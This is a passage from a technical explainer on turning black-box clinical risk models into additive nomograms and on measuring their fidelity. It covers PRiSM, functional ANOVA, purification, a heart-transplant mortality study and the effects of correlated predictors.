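with only the selected effects in the sums. A clinician looks up the contribution of each of the patient's values and adds them to the intercept. If the intercept is −2.4 and the contributions are +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3, the total is −1.8, which is a risk of 14%. For a two-way effect, the clinician has to look up two values jointly.

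Medical journals publish many "machine-learning nomograms", but Pigot and colleagues point out that these typically use the machine-learned model only to rank predictors. Researchers fit a boosted model, pick the predictors with the largest SHAP values, and enter them in an ordinary logistic regression with linear effects and no interactions. The regression loses the thresholds, curves and interactions that were the reason for using machine learning, whereas PRiSM keeps them.

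### A replacement, not a copy

The coefficients show how far a PRiSM nomogram departs from its source model. If the regression kept all 253 effects with coefficients of 1 and left the constant unchanged, the nomogram would reproduce the source model except for the source model's higher-order remainder. A coefficient of 0.5 halves a curve's height. A negative coefficient would turn the curve upside down, and a cut-off based on absolute size would not remove it, so the signs are worth checking.

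A nomogram that differs from the model it was made from can be better calibrated. On recent transplant patients, the IMPACT score had a calibration slope of 0.60, while the nomogram made from it had a slope of 0.99. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme.

A PRiSM nomogram cannot document a black box that remains in use, because the outcomes determine which effects stay in the nomogram. Suppose a black box has learned that risk rises with the donor's weight, but the deaths show no such trend. The lasso would probably drop donor weight, which would improve the nomogram. But a hospital that still used the black box would be predicting a higher risk for some patients for a reason that does not appear in the nomogram.

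### Relearning the shapes: the Partial Response Network

PRiSM's regression can stretch, shrink or remove a curve but cannot give it a new shape. The shapes come from a model that also contained higher-order effects, and they may suit a short nomogram poorly. An optional refit, the Partial Response Network (PRN), keeps the selected terms and learns their shapes again from the outcomes. The PRN is a neural network made of separate blocks, each of which takes either one predictor or a selected pair. The network adds the blocks' outputs to get the log-odds, so it cannot represent an interaction among three or more predictors.

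Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, in *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, describe how to build a PRN when the black box is itself a neural network. They used anchored effects rather than averages. Write $F_i$ for the original network's output when only predictor $i$ differs from its median, and $F_{ij}$ for its output when only $i$ and $j$ do. The lasso's weighted effects for a pair and its two predictors then rearrange to

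$$\beta_i f_i + \beta_j f_j + \beta_{ij} f_{ij} = \beta_{ij} F_{ij} + (\beta_i - \beta_{ij}) F_i + (\beta_j - \beta_{ij}) F_j + \text{constant}$$

Each $F$ on the right is the original network with most of its inputs switched off. The builder can therefore copy the original weights into one block per $F$ and multiply each block's output by the factor in front of that $F$. The PRN then gives the same predictions as the lasso model. Further training on the outcomes changes the shapes of the effects.

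Training can also mix one-way and two-way effects, because the blocks for a pair can learn an effect that depends on only one of its predictors. The last steps are therefore to decompose the trained PRN by functional ANOVA and apply the lasso again. Pigot and colleagues follow the same sequence but pass only the list of selected terms to the PRN, which learns the shape of each effect from the outcomes.

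Walters and colleagues tested the procedure on deaths in intensive care. On 1,507 test patients, a PRN with 12 terms had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.815 for the original network and 0.793 for an EBM with 24 terms. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.04 either way, which is too wide to rank the three models. The AUROC changed most for a support vector machine, another kind of black box. It had overfitted, with an AUROC of 0.989 on the training patients and 0.732 on the test patients. An additive model extracted from it by effects and lasso, without a refit, had an AUROC of 0.794 on the test patients, so it was not a faithful copy of the overfitted model.

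The shapes may depend less on the black box than the procedure suggests. *Open your black box classifier* (Lisboa, 2023) reports that retraining the additive network from fresh starting weights generally gives structure, shapes and accuracy very close to those of the model derived from the black box. In that case, the black box mainly helps to find the right terms.

### Fitting the model's own predictions

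Fitting the effects to a black box's predictions shows what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct. In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, Köhler and colleagues run the black box on a set of records, ignore the outcomes, and fit a neural additive model to the predictions. The additive model gives each effect its own small network and adds the outputs. The user can name the effects of interest and let one large network, which receives every predictor, capture the rest. Predictions contain no random noise, so training continues until the sum matches them almost perfectly.

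The fitted networks may still divide the prediction badly between one-way and two-way effects, so a second stage reassigns parts of it. Starting with the highest-order effects, the procedure finds the part that lower-order functions could reproduce, subtracts it, and adds it to those functions. It then moves down one order and repeats. The result satisfies a condition that Köhler and colleagues call stacked orthogonality: the sum of all effects of one order is uncorrelated with the sum of all effects of lower order. For pairs, this means

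$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_{i<j} f_{ij},\ \sum_i f_i\Big) = 0$$

The variance of the predictions then equals the sum of the variances for each order of effect, even when the predictors are correlated. In one simulation with ten correlated predictors, the one-way effects accounted for 51% of the variance, the two-way effects for 41%, and the remainder for about 8%.

Stacked orthogonality is a condition on totals, so unlike the generalised decomposition, it does not by itself require the effect of a particular pair to be uncorrelated with the curves of its two predictors. Köhler and colleagues therefore say their summary measures are not primarily meant for judging single predictors. They also limit the method to fairly small sets of predictors, since a 22-predictor model would need 253 networks for its one-way and two-way effects alone.

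Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID) estimates the effects with ordinary least squares instead of neural networks. The R package *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) finds the sum of one-way and two-way effects with the smallest squared difference from the model's predictions. It represents each curve and surface by values on a grid. Every effect must average to zero, and a two-way effect must also average to zero at each fixed value of either of its predictors. With independent predictors, MID should agree with the averaging method apart from grid and sampling error, but with correlated predictors the two can differ.

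The package measures the variation that the additive copy fails to capture with an "uninterpreted variation ratio", the copy's squared error divided by the variance of the model's predictions. For a neural network trained on simulated data with ten predictors, the ratio was 0.12% on the 2,000 training records and 0.53% on 2,000 new ones. Both are tiny, but the fourfold increase shows that an additive copy can overfit the predictions it was trained on, even though they contain no noise. A clinical team should therefore measure the ratio on patients whose data were not used to fit the copy.

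MID is fairly quick to compute. With 10,000 records and 16 predictors, the package estimated 3,400 grid values in 18 to 55 seconds with most of the solvers tested. Under the same settings, 22 predictors would require 6,325 grid values.

### Screening out interactions first

Fitting every possible interaction becomes impractical as the number of predictors grows. With 50 predictors, there are 20,875 effects that involve one, two or three predictors. In *Meta-ANOVA*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) use the trained black box to rule out most of these effects before fitting any.

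Meta-ANOVA's test relies on the fact that if a predictor has no interactions, changing it by a given amount has the same effect whatever the patient's other values are. In the A-and-B score, adding sign A raises the log-odds by 1 or by 3, depending on B. The variance of these two numbers is 1, so A has an interaction. Without the product term, the change would be 1 for everyone and the variance would be 0. For a continuous predictor, Meta-ANOVA moves the value slightly up and down to measure the slope of the model's output. It then calculates the variance of that slope across the other predictors' values and averages this variance over the predictor's own values.

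A pair of predictors remains a candidate only if both pass the test. If 6 of 22 predictors pass, 15 pairs remain instead of 231. A similar test on each remaining pair shows whether any three-way interaction could include it. Meta-ANOVA then uses small neural networks to fit the remaining effects to the black box's predictions.

Choi and colleagues tested the screening on ten artificial functions with known interactions. Its average AUROC for ranking interacting pairs of variables above non-interacting ones was 0.922, compared with 0.957 for a method designed specifically for neural networks and 0.764 for an older method based on decision rules. On German credit data, the AUROC for predictions was 0.787 with the original neural network and 0.778 with its additive version.

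Choi and colleagues also prove that the screening selects the right interactions as the amount of data grows, if the true function is smooth and the black box approaches it everywhere. This proof fits tree ensembles poorly because their predictions change in steps, so the measured slope depends on whether the small movement crosses a step. The test also combines one patient's value with other patients' remaining values, so some slopes may be measured at combinations of values that no patient could have.

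### Using the structure of the trees

When the black box is a tree ensemble, its splits provide a grid. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, treats one tree at a time. Suppose a tree splits creatinine clearance at 30 and 50 and bilirubin at 34. This gives three intervals of clearance, two of bilirubin and six combinations, so the effects consist of 11 unknown numbers plus a constant. TreeHFD finds the numbers that best reproduce the tree's predictions for a sample of patients, with a penalty if a one-way effect does not average to zero, or if the two-way effect does not do so within each interval of clearance and of bilirubin. The effects for the ensemble are the sums of the effects for the single trees.

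These are the conditions of the generalised decomposition, applied to intervals instead of exact values, so TreeHFD does not assume that the predictors are independent. It needs the trees themselves and a sample of records, but not a formula for how the patients are distributed. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of records, but exponentially with tree depth when there are many predictors, so the method best suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees.

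Bénard proves that the estimated effects of each tree converge to the correct ones as the sample grows. The proof covers a version that includes interactions of every order the tree can contain, while the default setting stops at pairs. On nine public datasets, the default left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance unexplained, so stopping at pairs left out little. The correlations between two-way effects and their one-way effects were at most 0.07. They were often above 0.5 for a popular algorithm that calculates SHAP values and SHAP interactions from trees, which means its interactions included much that one-way curves could have shown.

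The extracted effects can closely reproduce a model's predictions even when those predictions are poor. On a nutrition dataset, TreeHFD reproduced 97% of the variance in the ensemble's predictions, but the ensemble's accuracy was only 20%.

### Building the additive model directly

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) needs no extraction because it consists only of one-way and two-way effects. The training algorithm cycles through the predictors. For each one, it fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only that predictor, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model. After many rounds, the creatinine curve is the sum of the scaled outputs of all the creatinine trees.

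*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding only selected pairs to a model after its one-way curves are fitted, and introduced a fast way to rank them. The algorithm holds the one-way curves fixed and fits a crude model to each pair. This model cuts each predictor once, dividing the patients into four groups, and predicts a single number for each group. The pairs whose crude models remove the most remaining error rank highest, and the best of them get their own boosted trees. The ranking is fast because it does not require a full model for every pair, but it could miss an interaction that rises and falls several times along each predictor, since one cut cannot capture that pattern.

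An EBM uses the outcomes to fit its shapes and choose its pairs, so it cannot show what an existing black box has learned. It may also be longer than an extracted model. On the heart-transplant data, the EBM had 42 terms, 20 of them pairs, whereas the longest of the main PRiSM nomograms had 30 terms.

### Why a fitted additive model still needs purification

Two training runs can give an additive model the same predictions but divide them differently between one-way and two-way effects. For the A-and-B score, one run might start from a constant of −3, add 1 for each sign, and add another 2 when both are present. A second run might start from the same constant, add 3 for each sign, and subtract 2 when at least one is present. Both versions give every patient the same prediction, but a reader would conclude from the first that the signs are worse in combination and would see in the second a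 pair effect that only lowers the risk.

The two-way effects of the two versions are shown below, before and after purification. Half the patients have each sign, independently.

| | First version, B absent | First version, B present | Second version, B absent | Second version, B present | Either version purified, B absent | Either version purified, B present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
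| **A present** | 0 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Purification, which Lengerich and colleagues introduced, moves everything that a one-way effect could represent out of the two-way table. In the first version, the row for A present averages 1. Subtracting 1 from both of its cells and adding 1 to the one-way effect of A leaves every prediction unchanged. The row becomes −1 and +1, and the other row already averages zero. The columns now average −0.5 and +0.5, and moving these amounts to the one-way effect of B gives the purified table. Centring the one-way effects on zero then gives the same decomposition as the averaging method. Purifying the second version gives the same numbers.

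If the signs are correlated, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm alternates between them until every average is close enough to zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. By their bound, it takes about ten steps to reduce the misplaced amount to a thousandth of its original size. When they purified additive models trained on several real datasets, the effects after purification differed greatly from those before and sometimes contradicted them.

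The averages must be weighted by the number of patients in each cell, so the purified effects depend on the patients as well as the model. If only 10% of patients had each sign, and the signs were still independent, the same score would have a purified two-way effect of +1.62 instead of +0.5 for patients with both signs. The one-way effect of A would differ by 1.2 instead of 2 between patients with and without A. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore publish different curves, each correct for its own patients.

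InterpretML, the library most people use for EBMs, has a *purify* function that does this for a pair, given its table and the weights. Sun and colleagues (2022) instead impose the same condition while fitting the model, using a method called pureGAM. They prove that the best-fitting model is then unique and no less accurate.

The table compares what each method needs and what its developers or its construction can guarantee.

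| Method | What it needs | What it is fitted to | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRiSM | Any model that outputs a probability; patient records with outcomes | Shapes come from the model; selection and weights are fitted to outcomes | An additive formula, but not a match to the model's predictions |
| Partial Response Network | A list of selected terms; patient records with outcomes | Outcomes | No interactions among three or more predictors |
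| Köhler and colleagues' method | A model's predictions for a set of records | Predictions | Two-way effects, taken together, are uncorrelated with one-way effects taken together |
| Maximum Interpretation Decomposition | A model's predictions for a set of records | Predictions | The smallest squared error of any sum of one-way and two-way effects, up to the grid and the sample |
| Meta-ANOVA | A model that can be run on altered records | Predictions | The right interactions survive screening, given enough data, a smooth true function and an accurate model |
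| TreeHFD | The trees of an ensemble; a sample of records | Each tree's predictions | Convergence to each tree's decomposition, if all orders of interaction are included |
| Explainable boosting machine | Patient records with outcomes; no black box | Outcomes | No higher-order remainder, but no unique split into effects |
| Purification | A fitted additive model; the weight of patients in each cell | Nothing; it only rearranges effects | The same predictions, with a unique split for those weights |

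## How much of a clinical model's behaviour do the effects capture?

One-way and two-way effects explain a black box only as far as their sum reproduces its predictions. Researchers call this agreement fidelity. Measuring it takes a list of patients but not their outcomes. If $F(x)$ is the black box's log-odds for a patient and $G(x)$ is the log-odds from the sum of effects, then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{E[(F(X) - G(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(F(X))}$$

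A fidelity of 1 means that the two agree for every patient, and 0 means that the sum does no better than giving everyone the black box's average. Asashiba and colleagues call the fraction the "uninterpreted variation ratio", and many papers report the whole expression as a reconstruction R². When predictors are independent, fidelity equals the total importance share of the effects in the sum. For the A-and-B score, the one-way effects alone have a fidelity of 88.9%.

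### Fidelity and predictive performance

Predictive performance measures agreement with patients' outcomes, so a readable model can perform as well as a black box with no fidelity to its predictions. Suppose each of two signs is present in half the patients, independently, and the true risk of death is 5% with neither sign, 10% with one and 15% with both. One model uses only the first sign and gives a risk of 12.5% if it is present and 7.5% if it is absent. Another model does the same with the second sign. Both are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.57, but they give different risks to the half of patients who have exactly one sign. The second model's fidelity to the first is −1, which is worse than if it gave every patient the same risk.

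A hospital that replaces its black box with a low-fidelity model has to validate the new model separately, because it may predict different risks for the patients used to test the old one.

### The heart-transplant study

To test predictive performance, Pigot and colleagues trained their models on 32,543 patients who received a heart transplant in 2000–2016, chose the settings on 8,558 from 2017–2019, and tested the models on 9,255 from 2020–2022. In those three groups, 10.6%, 8.6% and 9.3% of patients died within a year. Splitting the patients by year makes the test harder than a random split would, because the US changed its rules for allocating donor hearts in 2018 and the later patients were sicker.

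Clinicians picked 57 candidate predictors from 1,293 registry variables. After dropping one that was entirely missing in one of the groups, the team ranked the rest by SHAP values in a preliminary boosted model and kept the top 22. They used these to train a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted model (XGBoost). The fifth source model was IMPACT, which has fixed published coefficients and its own 12 predictors. PRiSM had 22 one-way and 231 two-way candidate effects for each trained model, and 12 one-way and 66 two-way candidate effects for IMPACT.

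The team set the pass mark in advance. A source model with an AUROC of 0.645 has a margin of 0.145 above chance. A nomogram had to keep more than 90% of its source's margin, which is the same as requiring

$$T = \text{AUROC}_{\text{nomogram}} - 0.90 \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{source}} - 0.05 > 0$$

For the neural network, this gave a threshold of 0.6305. To pass, a nomogram needed the whole 95% confidence interval for *T*, not just the estimate, to be above zero.

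| Source model | Source AUROC | Nomogram AUROC | One-way + two-way terms | Calibration slope, source → nomogram | Observed ÷ predicted deaths, source → nomogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.630 | 9 + 0 | 0.602 → 0.988 | 0.642 → 0.861 |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 | 21 + 0 | 0.806 → 0.703 | 0.823 → 0.845 |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 | 20 + 10 | 0.739 → 0.784 | 0.808 → 0.845 |
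| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 | 14 + 8 | 0.730 → 0.891 | 0.810 → 0.917 |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 | 19 + 7 | 0.811 → 0.781 | 0.875 → 0.873 |

All five nomograms passed, with estimates of *T* from 0.012 to 0.023. The lowest confidence limit was 0.006, for the random forest. The nomograms would also have been about as useful as their source models for decisions that depend on whether a patient's risk exceeds a threshold between 5% and 20%.

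The calibration results are more mixed. Every model predicted too many deaths, probably because survival had improved since the training years. When the team added transplant year as a predictor, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths for the logistic regression rose from 0.823 to 1.018. The calibration slope moved towards 1 for three of the five nomograms, but fell from 0.81 to 0.70 for the logistic regression and slightly for XGBoost. The team did not formally test any of these differences.

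Every model, including the nomograms, ranked Black recipients less accurately than White recipients, with AUROCs 0.030 to 0.069 lower. The gap for Hispanic recipients was 0.005 to 0.053. Converting a model to a nomogram did not detectably change these gaps. The largest change was for IMPACT, whose nomogram had a higher AUROC than the original among White recipients (0.642 against 0.632) but a lower one among Hispanic recipients (0.594 against 0.614). The confidence interval for that change just included zero. Only 87 Hispanic recipients in the test group died, so it is hard to rule out a real loss of accuracy for them.

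### Shorter nomograms

Thirty terms, ten of them two-way, are a lot for a clinician to read, so the team also made a sparse version of each nomogram, with the fewest terms that kept 90% of the source's margin in the 2017–2019 group. These versions had 5 to 11 terms and no two-way effects, and all five failed on the 2020–2022 patients.

Three of the five still kept more than 90% of the margin by the point estimate, but their confidence intervals included zero. The procedure picked each sparse nomogram because it only just met the criterion in one group of patients, so the nomogram was unlikely to meet it convincingly in another.

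Refitting the curves with a Partial Response Network was enough for two of the five to pass, those from the logistic regression (9 terms) and XGBoost (11 terms). The neural network's ten-term version missed the threshold by 0.0003. IMPACT's point estimate kept more than 90% of the margin but was too uncertain to pass, and the random forest's point estimate fell short. Calibration slopes after the refit were between 0.91 and 1.02, better than those of most of the longer nomograms. The refitted XGBoost nomogram had no interactions and the same AUROC as its source, 0.646.

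Pigot and colleagues illustrate the neural network's ten-term nomogram with an invented high-risk patient. Each point is 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Being on a ventilator adds 9.4 points, a creatinine clearance of 25 adds 7.2, congenital heart disease adds 6.4 and dialysis adds 3.9. With the other six terms, the total is 39.8 points, which corresponds to a risk of 85.1%.

An omitted interaction could matter a great deal for a patient with several uncommon problems. In the training group, 2.1% of patients were on a ventilator, 3.6% were on dialysis and 2.6% had congenital heart disease. If these were independent, fewer than one of the 32,543 patients would have had all three. The nomogram adds up effects estimated mostly from patients with only one of these problems. If the sum were wrong for the few patients who have several, the AUROC over 9,255 patients would hardly change.

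### Controls with known structure

The logistic regression and IMPACT also served as controls, because their structure is known. PRiSM recovered the regression's straight lines and IMPACT's thresholds. It also selected no interactions for the regression at any lasso penalty, and it kept IMPACT's published groupings for the categorical predictors it selected.

These controls show that the software does not report interactions that are absent or smooth away real steps, but they test little else. If a model is a sum of one-way functions, averaging its predictions returns those same functions and every two-way effect is exactly zero, so the lasso has no interactions to select. IMPACT is also additive on the log-odds scale, so neither control could show whether PRiSM detects real interactions, or how much of a model's behaviour it misses when the model contains higher-order effects.

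In 2023, Walters and colleagues tested harder cases, using 10,000 artificial records with nine inputs, of which only two or three affected the outcome. In one task, the risk was high when exactly one of two inputs was high, which is a pure two-way effect. In two other tasks, the risk depended on one-way effects alone or on a mixture of one-way and two-way effects. When the source model was a neural network, PRiSM found the right effects in every task. With some other source models, it kept irrelevant effects as well as the relevant ones.

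In the fourth task the risk was the product of three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One-way and two-way effects cannot represent this exactly, but three one-way curves were enough to come close to the best possible AUROC. That looks like good news for anyone who wants to ignore higher-order effects. However, the task is much easier on the log-odds scale, where

$$\text{log-odds} = \log x + \log y + \log z - \log(1 - xyz)$$

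The first three terms are one-way effects, and the last is small unless all three inputs are close to 1. One-way effects account for about 99.5% of the variance of these log-odds, so the task contained almost no three-way interaction. A better test would make the risk high when an odd number of the three inputs is high. All the variance would then be in the higher-order remainder, which one-way and two-way effects don't capture.

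### What the pass mark could not detect

Pigot and colleagues' criterion compares AUROCs, so a model can meet it without resembling the source model. The team also fitted three additive models directly to the deaths, without using any of the black boxes. A generalised additive model with 22 one-way curves and no interactions had an AUROC of 0.645, which by the point estimate meets the criterion for all five source models. The EBM reached 0.647, while a neural additive model reached only 0.615. Pigot and colleagues acknowledge that good discrimination on this task did not require a black box.

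The signal in these data was also weak. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 for death and 0 for survival. Predicting the same 9.3% risk for every patient in the test group gives a score of 0.084, and the five main nomograms scored 0.083 or 0.084. With so little signal, leaving out most interactions reduced predictive performance only slightly.

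But a black box that has fitted noise can contain a lot of higher-order structure that does not help prediction. On its own training patients, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.713 and its nomogram had 0.671. The nomogram therefore kept only 80% of the forest's margin above chance on those patients, while XGBoost's nomogram kept 88% of XGBoost's margin, so both would have fallen below the 90% threshold. On the 2020–2022 patients, the forest and its nomogram had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.642 and 0.641.

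The most likely explanation is that the forest had learned patterns peculiar to its training patients and that the nomogram dropped many of them. This is an advantage if the nomogram replaces the forest, but it would be a serious fault if the nomogram were meant to document a forest still in use.

Neither the paper nor its supplement directly compares each patient's risk under the source model and the nomogram. Pigot and colleagues say in the supplement that a nomogram is not guaranteed to reproduce the source's risk for an individual, even when overall discrimination is preserved. The calibration figures show that some risks must have changed considerably, because IMPACT predicted about 1,340 deaths in the test group, an average risk of 14.5%, while its nomogram predicted about 1,000, an average of 10.8%. The nomogram's total was closer to the 859 deaths that occurred, but that improvement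 came from departing from IMPACT's predictions.

The confidence intervals give indirect evidence about how similarly the models rank patients. If two models rank patients alike, their AUROCs will rise and fall together from one sample to the next, and the interval for their comparison will be narrow. Working backwards from the published intervals gives a correlation between the two AUROCs of roughly 0.93 to 0.98 for the four trained models and about 0.8 for IMPACT. The rankings were therefore probably similar, at least for the trained models. But this calculation depends mostly on the 859 patients who died, and it does not measure how far apart the predicted risks were.

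Anyone who has the models could easily measure fidelity directly by running the source model and the nomogram on the same 9,255 patients and comparing the log-odds. Comparing the source model with the sum of all 253 effects, before any selection or reweighting, would also show how much the higher-order remainder matters. The rest of the disagreement between the source model and the nomogram would come from the lasso. Pigot and colleagues suggest that future work could fit the lasso to the source model's log-odds instead of the deaths. They expect this to preserve individual predictions, along with any miscalibration, which might suit a case where a regulator has approved a particular model.

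The older PRiSM benchmarks have the same limitation. In 2023, Walters and colleagues compared black boxes with their PRiSM versions on three real datasets, covering diabetes, credit risk and the space shuttle, and found no significant difference between any two models. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that only the first model classifies correctly with the number that only the second does. If each model is right about 20 patients whom the other gets wrong, the test finds no difference, although the models disagree about 40 patients. The diabetes and credit test sets also had only a few hundred records each, so the test could have missed a real difference in accuracy.

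### Fidelity measured on other datasets

Ferrere and colleagues measured fidelity on six public datasets. They fitted a sum of low-order effects to each model's predictions, using a version of functional ANOVA that allows for correlated predictors. The table gives the reconstruction R² for three kinds of model.

| Dataset | Effects in the sum | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
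| Pima diabetes | One-way and two-way | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Bike sharing | One-way and two-way | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| California housing | One-way and two-way (one-way only for the neural network) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Electrical grid | One-way and two-way | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Census income | One-way only | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Superconductivity | One-way only | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

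Low-order effects captured at least 85% of the variance in every case. The Pima data, from 768 women tested for diabetes, are the only medical records among the six datasets. The two black boxes trained on them were almost equally accurate, at 0.74 for XGBoost and 0.73 for the neural network, but the effects reproduced the neural network almost perfectly and left 15% of XGBoost's variance unexplained. The accuracy of these two models therefore did not indicate which one the effects describe better.

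Some of the missing variance comes from estimation error rather than higher-order structure. An EBM has no higher-order effects, so a perfect estimator would reproduce it completely wherever the sum includes both one-way and two-way effects. The EBM figures in those rows run from 0.89 to 0.99, so the shortfall must come from the estimator. Ferrere and colleagues kept it simple by design, and it builds the effects from a limited set of smooth functions. On the California data, the EBM lost 11% and XGBoost lost 14%, so estimation error may explain most of XGBoost's loss too. By comparison, Bénard's TreeHFD never left more than 3% unexplained in its own tests.

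Even with a fidelity of 0.85, the risk computed from the effects can differ noticeably from the model's prediction for an individual patient. If the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the effects miss 15% of the variance, the typical error is 0.6 × √0.15, or about 0.23. When the black box predicts a 10% risk, the effects would then typically give a risk between 8% and 12%. With a fidelity of 0.99, the range would be about 9.5% to 10.5%.

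The errors may also be concentrated in a few patients. If the effects matched the same model exactly for 99% of patients but were too low by 1 on the log-odds scale for the other 1%, fidelity would still be about 97%. For those patients, a black-box prediction of 23% risk would appear as 10%. Reports of a clinical explanation's fidelity should therefore also include the largest disagreements and which patients they affect.

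## What happens when clinical measurements are correlated?

Many clinical measurements are correlated because they respond to the same illness. The kidneys clear both creatinine and urea from the blood, so both rise when the kidneys fail. When blood pressure is very low, tissues get too little oxygen and release lactate, so low pressure and high lactate tend to occur together. Other predictors are correlated because they are calculated from the same measurement. Pigot and colleagues left serum creatinine out of their heart-transplant models because it overlapped with creatinine clearance. But they calculated clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which includes body weight, as does body-mass index, another of their predictors.

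When predictors are correlated, the variances of the effects no longer add up to the variance of the model's predictions. The usual way of averaging can also run the model on combinations of measurements that no patient could have.

### Variances that no longer add up

Suppose the two signs in the A-and-B score, −3 + A + B + 2AB, now usually occur together. Each sign is still present in half the patients, but 40% have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only A and 10% have only B. The correlation between the signs is then 0.6.

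The effects calculated under independence were ±1 for each sign and ±0.5 for the pair. With a constant of −1.5, they still add up to the score for every patient. But the pair's +0.5 now applies to 80% of patients, so the two-way effect averages 0.3 instead of zero. The variances of the three effects are 1, 1 and 0.16, which total 2.16, while the variance of the score is 3.36. The difference of 1.20 is twice the covariance between the one-way effects of A and B, which are now both positive or both negative in most patients. Dividing each effect's variance by the score's variance would give importance shares of 30%, 30% and 5%, leaving 36% of the variance unassigned.

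### Marginal and conditional averaging

With correlated predictors, there are two ways to average over the other predictors, and they give different results:

$$\text{marginal: } E[F(x_i, X_{-i})] \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } E[F(X) \mid X_i = x_i]$$

Here $X_{-i}$ stands for all of a patient's values except predictor $i$. Marginal averaging, the overwriting method described earlier, gives every patient the value $x_i$ and keeps their other values unchanged. Conditional averaging uses only the patients who actually have the value $x_i$.

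Marginal averaging creates combinations of values that no patient has. To find the effect of being on a ventilator in the transplant data, it runs the model on all 32,543 training patients as if each were on one. The most common category of another predictor, medical condition at transplant, is "not hospitalized", so many of the altered records describe people on ventilators outside hospital. PRiSM excludes impossible combinations within one variable, such as two primary diagnoses at once, but not between variables.

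Even a moderate correlation can produce unrealistic records when an analyst changes one measurement and leaves the others as they were. Suppose creatinine and urea are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. Among patients whose creatinine is two standard deviations above average, urea averages 1.2 standard deviations above its mean, with a spread of 0.8. If an analyst gives everyone that creatinine value without changing their urea, about a third of the altered records will have urea more than 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, compared with only about 2% of real patients with that creatinine.

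The training data do not constrain the model's predictions in such regions, so using those predictions is extrapolation. Herbinger and colleagues warn that extrapolation can make partial-dependence estimates inaccurate, especially for flexible models such as neural networks. Two models could give the same prediction for every real patient and still have different marginal curves if one levels off outside the data while the other keeps rising.

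### A product of two correlated measurements

The two averages can differ even if the model follows the same simple formula everywhere. Suppose its log-odds are $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal measurements with a correlation of 0.6. The product then has a mean of 0.6, which is the constant term, and a variance of 1 + 0.6² = 1.36. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) derive the two averages for models of this kind in *Model Interpretation*.

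For the marginal average, fix $x_1$ and average over everyone's second measurement:

$$E[x_1 X_2] = x_1 E[X_2] = 0$$

The curve is flat. Subtracting the constant puts it at −0.6 for every patient, and centring moves it to zero. So marginal averaging gives neither predictor a one-way effect and assigns all the variance to their two-way effect.

For the conditional average, use only patients whose first measurement is $x_1$. Their second measurement averages $0.6x_1$, so

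$$E[X_1X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1] = 0.6x_1^2, \qquad f_1(x_1) = 0.6x_1^2 - 0.6 = 0.6(x_1^2 - 1)$$

This curve is U-shaped. A patient two standard deviations above or below average on the first measurement has a one-way effect of +1.8.

Both curves are correct. For any one patient, the log-odds are a straight line in $x_1$ with slope $x_2$, not the U-shape of the conditional curve. Raising the first measurement raises the log-odds of patients with a positive second measurement and lowers those of patients with a negative one. These changes cancel across all patients. The conditional curve bends upwards because patients with an extreme first measurement tend to have a second that is extreme in the same direction, which makes the product positive.

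Conditional averaging leaves the one-way effects correlated with the interaction. Subtracting the constant and both curves from $x_1x_2$ gives a two-way effect that has a correlation of −0.46 with each curve. The variance of each one-way effect is 53% of the model's variance, and the variance of the two-way effect is 32%. These add up to 138%, and negative covariances between the effects offset the extra 38%.

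### Hooker's generalised decomposition

Hooker's 2007 paper defines the effects for correlated predictors as the solution of a fitting problem. The effects must add up to the model's predictions across the actual distribution of patients, and each effect must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its own predictors. For a pair, this means

$$E[f_{12}(X_1,X_2)\,g(X_1)] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad E[f_{12}(X_1,X_2)\,h(X_2)] = 0$$

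for all functions $g$ and $h$. The two-way effect therefore contains nothing that a curve for either predictor could reproduce.

This condition is weaker than the one for independent predictors, where any two effects are uncorrelated. In the generalised version, the two-way effect of creatinine and urea must be uncorrelated with the curves for creatinine and urea. But those two curves may be correlated with each other, and the two-way effect may be correlated with the curve for age.

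The condition follows from least squares. Suppose the best fit to the model using only functions of fewer predictors left an error that was correlated with one such function. Adding a small multiple of that function to the fit would reduce the error, so the fit could not have been the best. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) gives this argument as a formal proof.

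To apply it to the product, use an equivalent condition that Lengerich and colleagues state: the two-way effect must average zero among patients with any given value of $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$. The two measurements play the same role, so try the same curve for each, $a(x^2 - 1)$, with an unknown height $a$. The two-way effect is then

$$f_{12} = x_1x_2 - 0.6 - a(x_1^2 - 1) - a(x_2^2 - 1)$$

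Among patients with a given $x_1$, the product minus 0.6 averages $0.6(x_1^2-1)$, as before, and $x_2^2 - 1$ averages $0.36(x_1^2-1)$. The two-way effect averages zero only if

$$0.6 - a - 0.36a = 0, \qquad a = \frac{0.6}{1.36} \approx 0.44$$

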